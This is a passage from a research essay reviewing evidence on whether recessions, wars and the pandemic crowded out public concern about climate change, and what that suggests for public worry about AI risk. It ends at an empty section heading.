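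The searches are a weak measure of attention. Many people who type "unemployment" want to claim benefits, and Google's figures give each term's share of all searches, so a surge in one subject slightly lowers the share of the rest. The survey result is more informative because it covers belief and policy support. But the states that lost the most jobs also differed in other ways that could have affected opinion, including how far house prices had fallen.

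Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal made the broadest case for an economic explanation in a 2012 paper that drew on more than thirty years of American polls and on surveys from European countries. They argued that economic insecurity was the most likely cause of the decline in climate concern, and that partisan conflict, biased news coverage and unusual weather could not explain its timing or suddenness. Scruggs said in UConn Today's *Climate Change Skepticism Stems from Recession, UConn Study Finds* that it was unsurprising that a bad economy pushed climate change down people's list of priorities, but puzzling that it also made them doubt the science. One possible explanation is that people who fear for their jobs find it uncomfortable to believe in a danger whose remedy might eliminate more jobs, and doubting the danger removes the discomfort.

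Scruggs and Benegal also predicted that concern would rebound only when the job market improved. The Gallup figures partly support this. Between 2007 and 2010, unemployment rose by 5.5 points and strong worry fell by 13 points, or about 2.4 points of worry for each point of unemployment. Between 2010 and 2016, unemployment fell by 4.9 points and worry rose by 9 points, or about 1.8 for each point. These ratios are similar enough to suggest a real link, but they are likely to overstate it because they attribute to unemployment the effects of everything else that happened in those years. The timing of the fall in worry also fits the link less well. Unemployment rose most between March 2008 and March 2009, when strong worry fell by three points. Over the next year, unemployment rose by only 1.2 points, but worry fell by six.

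Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes*, used survey data from 2006 to 2014 to test whether economic fear produces doubt about climate change in both parties. Being a Republican or a conservative was strongly associated with disbelief in human-caused climate change, but higher local unemployment and a sense of economic risk also made denial more likely, among Democrats as well as Republicans. Benegal and Scruggs's review of this research, *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, treats economic risk as an explanation that complements partisanship and advises reformers to launch environmental measures in better economic times.

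European data help because Europe had no fight between Republicans and Democrats. Duijndam and van Beukering (2021), in *Understanding public concern about climate change in Europe, 2008–2017*, analysed answers from more than 155,000 people in 28 countries. Their statistical model separates changes within a country over time, such as Spain in 2008 and 2012, from differences between countries, such as Spain and Sweden. This matters because richer countries may worry more about the climate for reasons unrelated to the business cycle. Their results support the link between economic conditions and climate concern, but they found that right-wing populism mattered too, so politics is still part of the explanation in Europe.

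Economic insecurity may reduce support for costly policies more clearly than it reduces general concern. Someone in a declining industrial town can worry about warming and still oppose a fuel tax. The Loop's *Explaining varying attitudes towards climate change measures in Western Europe* reports on research that combined the European Social Survey with data for 186 regions and separated broad environmental concern from support for specific climate measures. Economic insecurity was a major reason people were reluctant to support expensive measures.

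### The evidence that politicians did it

The rival explanation is based on elite cues, the signals from politicians and other prominent figures that people use to form their opinions. Few voters read climate research, so they look to leaders they trust. In February 2015 Senator James Inhofe, a Republican, carried a snowball onto the Senate floor as evidence against global warming, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat on the same committee, answered him. Guber, in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2016), uses the exchange to show how deep the partisan division had become. Republicans who saw it on the news learned what a senator from their party thought, though little about the climate itself.

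Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, set out to measure how much such cues mattered compared with the economy, the weather, the media and campaign groups. No single pollster had asked the same question often enough to track opinion quarterly, so they built an index from 74 surveys by six polling organisations, covering 14 different questions and 84,086 respondents between 2002 and 2010.

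The political scientist James Stimson had devised a method that compares each question only with itself. Averaging the answers directly would make concern look higher in quarters when pollsters happened to ask questions that people agree with more readily. Suppose one pollster finds 40% calling climate change a major threat in spring and 36% in autumn, a ratio of 0.90. Another finds 60% calling it a serious problem in spring and 57% in autumn, a ratio of 0.95. The average ratio is 0.925, so an index of 50 in spring would fall to about 46 in autumn (50 × 0.925). Questions whose results move in step with the rest count for more. Questions can also fill gaps left by others, so the index has a value every quarter.

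The method assumes that all 14 questions measure the same underlying attitude. That is reasonable for "serious problem" and "major threat", but we can't tell from the index whether people became less frightened or just more willing to choose a milder answer.

According to Ohio State University's *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), the index stayed between about 41 and 45 from 2002 to 2005, climbed to a peak of about 53 in the third quarter of 2007, and fell below 45 by the end of 2008. It rose briefly in spring 2009, then dropped back to its earlier level and stayed there through 2010.

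Brulle and colleagues measured elite cues by counting congressional press statements on climate change by each party, climate hearings and votes on climate bills. They compared these with factors including unemployment, economic output, the price of oil and American war deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. Elite cues had the largest effect on concern, followed by the economy, while extreme weather had no effect. News coverage also affected concern, but the amount of coverage mostly followed what politicians and campaigners were doing.

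The peak fits this account. In 2006 and 2007 Republicans such as Senator John McCain were working with Democrats on climate legislation, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* was winning awards. Then the parties moved apart, and by 2010 Republican voting against environmental measures had reached its highest recorded level. Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, also blame the wars and the financial collapse for part of the decline.

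The ranking of politics above the economy is less certain than it sounds, partly because the index has only 36 quarterly observations, from a period with one recession and one major reversal by a party. State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University blog, noted that the model explains nearly 80% of the variation in concern, but a model with many explanatory variables can fit a short series well by chance. The researchers also tried adding the previous quarter's index as an explanatory variable, because opinions carry over from one quarter to the next, and none of the other variables remained statistically significant. They left the term out of their main results, citing statistical work that shows it can hide real effects when the other variables follow trends. That choice is defensible, but the findings depend on leaving the term out.

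Two of the three researchers later extended the index through 2013. They again found effects for elite cues and the economy, and this time for weather as well. They acknowledged that the model was probably too complicated for only about fifty observations, and they called their conclusions tentative. Since three more years of data could change the result for weather, the exact shares assigned to politics and unemployment deserve little trust.

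Other studies look at which politicians people respond to. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) built a measure of climate scepticism from nearly 200 polls between 1986 and 2014 and used software to code party messages in news coverage. They argue that prominent Democrats provoked a backlash among Republican voters by speaking out for climate action. If so, Gore's film may have raised concern in the short term but weakened it among Republicans later. Brulle and Jenkins put more weight on Republican leaders questioning how serious the problem was.

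The split between voters was growing before the recession. McCright and Dunlap (2011) used ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 and found that liberals and conservatives moved steadily apart on global warming. Education tended to increase concern among Democrats but had a weaker or even negative effect among Republicans. Job losses are unlikely to have caused that pattern, since graduates of both parties faced the same economy. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, recall that supporters of climate action were optimistic when Barack Obama won the presidency in November 2008. The divide kept widening during his time in office.

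Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that worry about other environmental problems followed partisan patterns similar to those for climate change. American voters may have been sorting themselves by party on the environment as a whole, with global warming as the most visible example.

### Why the polls cannot settle it

Suppose a recession raises unemployment, and a Republican senator who once supported a climate bill speaks against it because he thinks his voters will no longer accept higher energy prices. If his speech makes his supporters less concerned about climate change, a statistical model would attribute the drop to an elite cue, although the recession set it off. The senator might also have spoken out because polls already showed concern falling. Brulle and colleagues' variables record what politicians did, but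 not why they did it.

Pew recorded the 14-point fall in belief, and the Eurobarometer the fall in concern, before the November 2009 email leak that critics named "Climategate". The leak may have deepened the decline in 2010, but it did not start it. Hackers had taken the emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, and sceptics presented them as proof that scientists had manipulated data, a charge that later inquiries rejected.

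In *Public interest in climate change declining, but unaffected by recent scandals*, a post by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against climate regulation, the researcher William Anderegg suggests the recession may have drawn attention away from climate change. Myron Ebell, who led the institute's climate work, instead said that campaigners had exaggerated and the public had seen through them, in what he called a "long-term slide of this issue into irrelevance". Worry reached record levels after 2016, which counts against a long-term slide, though fatigue with alarming claims may have contributed to the dip in concern.

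The start of the decline is harder to date. Brulle and Jenkins put it in late 2007, when unemployment had barely risen and the financial collapse was almost a year away. The index then fell most of the way to its old level during 2008, before the Senate fight over the climate bill, which the House passed in June 2009 and the Senate never voted on. But in Gallup's series, more than half of the fall in strong worry came after March 2009, when party conflict was at its height. The economy therefore looks more important in the index than in Gallup's series, even though Brulle and colleagues concluded from the index that politics mattered more.

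The recession and party conflict probably both reduced concern about climate change. American party leaders alone can't easily explain the evidence from Europe or from Kahn and Kotchen's comparison of states. But unemployment frightened people in both parties, so it is just as hard to see how it would have widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The economy's clearest effect was on people's priorities, while party conflict probably explains more of why concern among Republicans did not recover. Polls that sample different people each time can't separate the two causes much further, so Mildenberger and Leiserowitz interviewed the same people before and after the crash.

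If a recession came while Democrats and Republicans still broadly agreed on AI safety, the American record suggests that the priority people give the issue would fall quickly, and their concern would fall less. A recession during a partisan fight over an AI bill would more closely resemble the climate case, and the declines in one party could last a decade.

### A second test: inflation and war after 2021

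Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and American inflation reached 9.1% that June, its highest rate in four decades. Concern about the climate dipped but did not collapse. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, 70% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming in September 2021 and 64% in December 2022. In Gallup's annual polls from 2022 to 2024, roughly four in ten worried a great deal, close to the 2007 peak. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Republicans and Democrats Continue Clash over Climate Change* reported that 52% of Americans called climate change a critical threat in September 2023. In March 2025, 48% told Gallup they expected global warming to pose a serious threat to them in their lifetime, the highest share Gallup had recorded.

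Climate change ranked much lower when people had to weigh it against other problems. In January 2023, 37% of Americans told Pew that it should be a top priority for the president and Congress, which placed it 17th of 21 issues. When Gallup asked Americans whether to prioritize the environment or economic growth, 65% chose the environment in 2019. Only about half did in 2021, after the pandemic recession, and just over half did in 2022 and 2023.

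The difference between concern and priority is even clearer in the Eurobarometer, because the war was closer. In 2021, 78% of EU citizens called climate change a very serious problem, and 77% did in 2023. But on the question of the single most serious problem facing the world, climate change fell from first place to third, behind poverty and armed conflict.

Inflation seems to have some effect of its own. Circular Online, a trade publication, reports that Jonas Peisker, a researcher at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, found that Europeans show more environmental concern when incomes are high and inflation is low. Rising energy prices reduced concern up to a point, after which concern rose again. This suggests that a crisis can eventually increase concern about an issue if people come to see the two as connected, as Europeans may have done with gas imports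 and renewable energy.

Support for climate policy also held up. Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views* reports that large majorities of Americans favoured various policies to reduce warming in 2024, though the parties remained far apart. But Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Climate Change and Policies to Address the Issue* (2024) found mixed views on how such policies would affect the economy.

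In these years climate concern faced war and high prices, but not mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate was below 4% for most of 2022, compared with almost 10% in early 2010. Most households were paying more for food and petrol but still drawing a wage, whereas Scruggs and Benegal thought fear of losing a job had reduced climate concern in the Great Recession. The climate polls therefore give more reason to expect AI concern to survive another war or burst of inflation than a recession with heavy job losses.

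## Panel surveys and experiments: does a new worry push out an old one?

The first panel survey of American climate attitudes tested whether the recession had changed the minds of the people it hit hardest. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz, who runs Yale University's programme on climate opinion, published it in 2017. In 2011 they re-interviewed 1,043 people who had first been surveyed in October 2008, a few weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Unemployment rose from 6.5% to about 9% between the two interviews.

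### Did the people hit hardest change their minds?

A panel lets researchers compare each person with their earlier self. For example, a man who has always doubted global warming might live in a town where the factory closes during a recession, while a woman who has always believed in it lives in a prosperous suburb. A single survey after the recession would make it look as though hardship causes doubt. A panel would show that the man had the same doubts in 2008 and 2011, which is evidence against the idea that losing the factory changed his mind.

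Mildenberger and Leiserowitz measured hardship using people's own reports of how much the recession had affected their households, employers' records of jobs in each county, and local house prices. They found little evidence that hardship reduced people's belief that global warming was happening or the priority they wanted the government to give it.

Belief in global warming did fall among the panel, but changes in respondents' beliefs were strongly correlated with changes in how their own member of Congress voted on environmental bills, according to *Policy Update* from NCEL, a network of American state legislators who work on the environment. This supports the elite-cue explanation at the individual level. However, the 2010 midterm elections took place between the two interviews, so people who had already become less supportive of climate policy may have elected the members who voted against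 it.

Mildenberger and Leiserowitz's panel result conflicts with Kahn and Kotchen's finding that concern fell most in states where unemployment rose most. Kahn and Kotchen compared different people over time, which is a weaker method than following the same people. But fewer than half of the 2,164 people who completed the 2008 questionnaires took part in 2011, although Mildenberger and Leiserowitz found that this dropout did not change their conclusions. The panel of about a thousand people may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

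A bigger difficulty is that everybody lived through the recession, so comparing people it hit hard with people it hit lightly can only reveal effects that differed between the two groups. If news of bank failures frightened a teacher with a secure job as much as a builder who had lost his, both might have given climate change a lower priority, and the comparison would miss the change. The panel is therefore good evidence that personal hardship did not cause the fall in belief, but weaker evidence that the recession had no effect on the whole country.

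### The pandemic as a natural experiment

COVID-19 gave researchers a cleaner test because it was a frightening new threat that appeared suddenly in early 2020 and had nothing to do with climate politics. Several teams had interviewed people about climate change shortly before and could interview them again.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly. The fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. That is 0.09 of a standard deviation, and researchers normally call anything below 0.10 negligible. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When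 asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% climate change. For the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19.

Worry about climate change did fall a little in Norway. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, followed 7,998 people from January 2020, before the virus had reached the country, to January 2021. Among everyone who answered each survey, average worry fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. People born in 1980 or later showed no significant change.

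Among 2,065 of their respondents, Gregersen and colleagues found no relationship between fear of infection and loss of climate worry, and people who feared infection more were slightly more worried about the climate. If fear of the virus had pushed out worry about the climate, the people most afraid of infection should have lost the most climate worry. But the researchers measured that fear only once, in January 2021, when months of bad news may have numbed people. Norway also had few deaths, and most respondents were not very afraid of catching the virus. If people can only worry so much, many Norwegians may not have come close to that limit.

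Two other studies found no fall in concern about the climate. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Germans became more concerned about their health and the economy but no less concerned about the climate, and their climate concern may have grown stronger for a time. *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) compared national surveys from 28 European countries. Concern about climate change rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, with a slight rise in the final year. People who were more afraid of COVID-19 also worried more about the climate.

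Stefkovics and colleagues conclude that fear of the virus reinforced climate concern. Their data can't establish that, because they compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Some people worry about everything, and they would report a lot of fear about both the virus and the climate even if neither fear affected the other.

### Why one British panel found a decline

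Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, reached the opposite conclusion using the British Election Study, a large online panel. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0, full priority for economic growth, to 10, full priority for the environment. Between November 2019 and June 2020, the average answer moved about 0.26 to 0.28 points towards growth. The share of people naming climate change or the environment as the most important issue also fell by about one percentage point.

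| Study | Same people? | Dates | What people rated or chose | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evensen and colleagues, UK | Yes | April 2019, June 2020 | How serious climate change is | None on three measures; down 0.10 out of 5 on one |
| Gregersen and colleagues, Norway | Yes | January 2020, January 2021 | How worried they are about climate change | Down about 0.1 out of 5 |
| Stefkovics and colleagues, 28 countries | No | 2016, 2020, 2021 | Concern about climate change | Up strongly by 2021, with a slight rise in the last year |
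| Beiser-McGrath, UK | Yes | November 2019, June 2020 | Environment or growth; most important issue | Down about 0.3 out of 10; down about 1 percentage point |

Both British panels did their second interviews in June 2020, so the pandemic had reached the same stage. The main difference is that Evensen and colleagues measured how serious people thought the problem was, while Beiser-McGrath measured how it ranked against the economy and other issues. Beiser-McGrath therefore found that the problem fell in priority, although the paper describes this as a decline in concern.

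The starting dates also differ. Evensen and colleagues first interviewed people a few days before the protest group Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in central London, and about two months before Britain made net-zero emissions a legal target. Beiser-McGrath's baseline came after both. If British concern rose during 2019 and then fell partway back in 2020, Evensen and colleagues would find almost no change and Beiser-McGrath would find a decline. Evensen and colleagues thought this unlikely. Only about 3% of their sample said they or a family member had joined the youth climate strikes, and people who had heard about such events did not change their views more than people who had not.

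Neither British team had a comparison group, because the pandemic affected everyone in the country. Beiser-McGrath had to assume that nothing else changed people's priorities between the two interviews. But a general election campaign was just beginning in November 2019, and parties were making promises about the environment, so some of the decline may be due to the campaign ending.

Beiser-McGrath compared people whose finances changed in different ways. People who were comfortable with their living costs before the pandemic but then became worried about them shifted strongly towards favouring growth over the environment, as the finite pool of worry hypothesis suggests. But people who kept their jobs also shifted towards growth, while people who were out of work throughout shifted towards the environment. Beiser-McGrath concludes that people put the economy first mainly to protect what they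 still have. The unemployed groups were small, so this conclusion is plausible but not firmly established.

Beiser-McGrath thinks earlier panels found no effect because the downturns they covered were too mild. That explanation doesn't fit the Great Recession well, although Mildenberger and Leiserowitz started their panel after it had begun. British output fell by about a fifth in the spring of 2020, but the government was paying most of the wages of workers sent home, and unemployment barely rose. The British panels are therefore a better test of a sudden shock than of mass job losses.

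### Attention fell while worry did not

Most of these studies took only two readings, many months apart, and none of the panels had separate measures of attention and worry. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Elke Weber and colleagues (2023) took more frequent readings and measured attention separately from worry, to test whether people have a finite pool of worry or a finite pool of attention.

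The researchers worked in six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. An early presentation of the project, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues' *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), lists about 15,000 survey responses collected between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative American sample in April 2020, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. In the surveys, people reported how much attention they were paying to threats including climate change, terrorism and economic problems, and how worried they were about them. The researchers also tracked daily COVID-19 cases.

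As cases rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not. In the early results, worry about both rose. Terrorism is a useful check because no protest movement or new law had been keeping it in the public eye in 2019. It followed the same pattern, which suggests the finding isn't specific to climate change, although people had known about both threats for decades.

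The early results also showed that when a person became more worried about COVID-19, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. Because each person is compared with themselves, people who always worry about everything can't explain this pattern, but mood still could. Someone having a terrible week may give every threat a higher score, and the two worries would rise together without either causing the other.

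Sisco and colleagues considered whether people linked the two threats because they seemed alike, since both are global and involve scientists warning the public. Similarity explained only part of the relationship. Being frightened by one danger may also make people more alert to others.

COVID-19 drew attention away from unrelated subjects. But attention to the economy and unemployment rose along with attention to COVID-19, in both tweets and news coverage, because the pandemic was also closing businesses.

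Lost attention may still matter if it reduces worry later. CU Boulder's *waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments by the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and colleagues, who found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth tackling. Van Boven argued that a risk also comes to seem less dangerous when nobody is thinking about it. Sisco and colleagues saw no such decline in worry over about eight months, but a slower one would fit the Great Recession, when strong worry about global warming kept falling until 2011, long after the financial panic had ended.

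### People living through a war

The war in Ukraine is a harsher test than the pandemic was in most of Europe. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023, about a year and a half into the full-scale invasion. Among the just over half who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about suffering from extreme weather linked to climate change in the next three years, compared with 44% of those who said the war had affected them least. After allowing for age, sex and region, Błaszczyk and Dyczek estimated that the people hit hardest had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low worry.

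This doesn't show that war increases climate worry, because nobody had asked the same people before the invasion. The link may also exist simply because people who choose the top of one scale often choose the top of the next. It appeared only among those who gave the war the maximum score of 10, and people who scored it from 6 to 9 were not clearly more worried about the climate than those who scored it lower. The climate question was also about droughts and storms in the near future, which are easier to fear than warming decades away, and Ukraine was having a drought at the time. Still, if people had a small, fixed capacity for worry, those whose lives the war had overturned should have worried least about the climate, but they reported the most worry.

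Worry would be less useful to a campaigner if it didn't lead to action. Ekinci and Van Lange, in *Lost in between crises*, looked at whether the threat of COVID-19 weakened people's motivation to act on climate change. Błaszczyk and Dyczek report that in Ekinci and Van Lange's British research the threat did not reduce people's environmentally friendly behaviour or intentions.

### Experiments on economic worry

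Researchers can't randomly assign a recession, but they can randomly choose which people to prompt to think about the economy before asking them about something else. Kenny (2018), in *The role of economic perceptions in influencing views on climate change*, did this with 1,751 British adults in December 2015. Half were asked how well they thought the British economy was doing before they answered questions about climate change, and the other half were asked afterwards. Asking about the economy first made people more likely to have their opinion of it in mind, but was not meant to change that opinion.

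Thinking about the economy had no detectable effect on whether people believed that humans were changing the climate, but it did affect whether they wanted radical steps immediately. The main alternative was to take time and avoid harming "our standard of living". Among people who thought the economy was doing well, thinking about it raised support for immediate radical steps from 39% to 47%. It cut support from 47% to 39% among those who thought the economy was neither good nor bad, and from 54% to 50% among those who thought it was quite bad.

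The people with the gloomier view of the economy changed less than the neutral ones, which is not quite what we would expect if new worries crowd out old ones. Perhaps they already had the economy in mind, so a reminder added little. Kenny also left out the 109 people who thought the economy was very bad, partly because all of that group's Green Party voters happened to be in one half of the experiment. A severe recession would put large numbers of people in this group.

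For a rough estimate of the reminder's effect in a recession, suppose 10% of people thought the economy was good, 20% thought it was neither good nor bad, and 70% thought it was bad. If each group reacted as Kenny's respondents did, the reminder would lower support for urgent action by 3.6 points (0.8 − 1.6 − 2.8 = −3.6). Party made a much bigger difference in Kenny's results, where support for urgent action was 64% among Liberal Democrat voters and 36% among Conservatives, other things being equal.

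In an earlier experiment, Kachi, Bernauer and Gampfer (2015) tried to change people's opinions of the economy directly, by showing them facts that made it look either good or bad. They found no effect on support for climate policy. Kenny suggests the facts didn't change anyone's view of the economy, because people tend to have settled opinions about it. If so, we can learn little from the experiment about what would happen if those opinions did change.

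In *Credible Threat*, a 2020 American survey experiment by Ann Bostrom and colleagues, people were more likely to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on, the coronavirus or climate change. The researchers took this as evidence for a finite pool of worry, but it fits a finite pool of attention at least as well. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe two European experiments with conflicting results. Genschel and colleagues found that mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies, compared with mentioning only the climate. Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action.

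In all of these experiments, people answered within minutes of reading or thinking about something. The experiments give good evidence that the reminder caused the difference, which panels rarely can, but they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. A recession reminds people of the economy every day for a year or more.

### Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

The largest set of experiments on competing worries is about AI. Critics of AI safety campaigners often argue that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

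Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's about its present harms, and the third's about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

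The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce ratings of present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms.

One result in the second experiment did point towards distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5% test by luck. After they corrected for this, the result was just short of statistical significance. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. Across all groups in that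 experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

The study is strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss AI's present harms, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a recession. The participants rated capability, likelihood and impact rather than how worried they felt, and a person can judge a harm likely without worrying much about it. Both sets of dangers also came from AI, so reading about one could easily remind people of the other. Anyone forecasting concern about catastrophic AI risk also needs to know about the reverse effect, whether a pressing, present worry weakens a distant one.

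The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* uses Hoes and Gilardi's results to argue that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false, while accepting that distraction sometimes happens. That assumption seems right for different worries about AI, but applying it to worries about AI and about paying the rent is a bigger step because they have less in common.

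Institutions may behave differently from individuals because they have the limited capacity that Hilgartner and Bosk described. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave open whether a focus on existential risk diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention from present harms.

### A familiar threat and a new one

Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry over the previous decade. Attitudes tend to become more stable as people get to know a subject, which is another reason to think concern about AI, much of it recent, would be easier to shift than concern about climate change.

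If concern about AI proved as stable as climate concern did in Britain and Norway, most polls would not detect a fall. The largest fall Evensen and colleagues found on any of their seriousness measures was 0.09 standard deviations. If concern about AI follows a bell curve across the population and a shock lowered it by that much, Quinnipiac's 38% who are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival would become about 35%, and the 73% who are at least somewhat concerned would become about 70%. Two polls of a thousand people each can't reliably detect a change that small. By comparison, strong worry about global warming fell 16 points between 2007 and 2011.

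The length of time studied may explain part of the difference. The pandemic panels lasted between seven and 14 months, while strong worry in Gallup's polls took four years to reach its lowest point. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz covered nearly three years, but they tracked belief and priority rather than worry. No panel has followed people's worry about a new technology through a long recession. To run one on AI, researchers would have to interview people before a recession started and ask about their finances as well as AI.

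## News and online attention: how quickly crises displace other subjects

Daily counts of news stories and social media posts reveal changes too brief for panel surveys to detect. A crisis can displace nearly all coverage and discussion of another subject within days, and a dramatic event can revive attention to that subject while the crisis continues. The counts are less reliable than surveys for measuring how worried people are.

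### Climate posts during the pandemic

In spring 2020 Americans began sharing much less climate news on Facebook. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) used counts of every link that American users shared between August 2019 and December 2020, and classed a link as climate-related if its title or blurb contained "climate change" or "global warming". Until March 23, 2020, climate links made up a median of 0.25% of each day's shares. Over the next four and a half months the median was 0.05%, a fall of 80%. The raw number of climate links also fell, so their share didn't drop just because people were posting more about the virus. But the earlier period included the global climate strikes of September 2019 and Australia's bushfires, so some of the fall may have been a return from an unusually high level.

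Sharing rebounded in autumn 2020, during record wildfires in the western United States, although COVID-19 cases were rising again. The rebound was largest in the West and soon faded. An AI incident could likewise draw attention during a recession, but perhaps only briefly.

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, looked for the same effect on Twitter. They collected every tweet that mentioned climate change from 2019 to 2021, almost 19 million, as Smirnov explained in WRVO's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022). In a regression analysis of daily counts, they found that people posted fewer climate tweets when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, even though more people were using Twitter in 2020 and 2021 than before. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern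 About Climate Change* (2022), the tweets also contained less fear and anger at those times. Smirnov and Hsieh took these results as support for the finite pool of worry.

Fewer and calmer tweets don't necessarily mean less worry, because the mix of people tweeting can change. Suppose frightened individuals normally write 40 climate tweets a day, while charities, companies and scientists write 60 in a more neutral tone. When a pandemic starts, the individuals halve their climate tweets because they are busy writing about the virus. The total falls from 100 to 80 and the fearful share from 40% to 25%, but nobody has become less afraid of climate change. Surveys avoid this problem by asking people directly, as in the six-city study by Sisco and colleagues, where attention fell but worry did not.

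A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), covered nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It scored emotion with three word lists and controlled for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 election. Fear and anxiety in climate tweets again fell when COVID-19 surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, which suggests that a crisis displaces other subjects most while it is new. If so, a long recession would probably draw the most attention away from AI safety in its first months.

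### Competition for space in the news

*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) quantified the limited space that Hilgartner and Bosk described. A typical American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories. If a war took six of them, all other subjects shared the rest.

Zhu tested whether the public's priorities work in a similar way, using weekly data from June 1990 to April 1991. The federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and a recession were then the three problems Americans named most often. Zhu counted stories about each on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three networks' evening newscasts, and took the share of people naming each as the most important problem from 16 polls. In the model, news about a subject wins over people who had been naming something else, and news about its rivals draws people away:

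change in salience = b × (news about the subject × share naming its rivals) − c × (news about its rivals × share naming the subject)

People shifted their concern between the deficit and the war at similar rates in both directions, but at different times. They shifted toward the war after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and again as the American-led military build-up grew, and toward the deficit around the federal government shutdown that October.

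The recession was an exception, because news about the deficit or the war increased the share of people naming it. Zhu attributes this to reporters often speculating about what the deficit and the war would do to the economy. This suggests that AI stories that mention lost jobs could help keep a recession at the top of voters' lists.

Zhu had only 16 polls covering 48 weeks, so most of the weekly figures are estimates drawn between polls. The three subjects also accounted for only about 40% of answers, and the model leaves out people who moved to or from any other subject. Later research found similar competition, though. Zhu and Winson Peng studied about 60 years of the American public agenda and found that competition between subjects was stronger than cooperation or coexistence, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a post by Zhu's research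 centre in Hong Kong. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, found that subjects displaced one another in online news, blogs and tweets in the four months after the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014.

Coverage of one subject may increase coverage of related subjects rather than displace it. The media researcher Monika Djerf-Pierre analysed all the environmental stories on Swedish public television's main news programme from 1961 to 2010. When coverage of one environmental problem rose, coverage of others tended to rise too. In times of crisis, economic and war news displaced environmental stories. If AI coverage follows this pattern, more stories about chatbots harming children would tend to bring more stories about losing control of AI, and a recession or a war could displace both.

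Coverage can also stay low for years. The Conversation's *Cycle of silence* reports that British press coverage of climate change fell more than fivefold between 2007 and 2012, while coverage of terrorism remained fairly high. The media researcher Richard Thomas compared the BBC's and ITV's 10pm bulletins from 2007 with those from 2014. The economy received much more attention in 2014, and environmental subjects had almost disappeared, even though the British recession had ended in 2009.

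### How fast attention to one event fades

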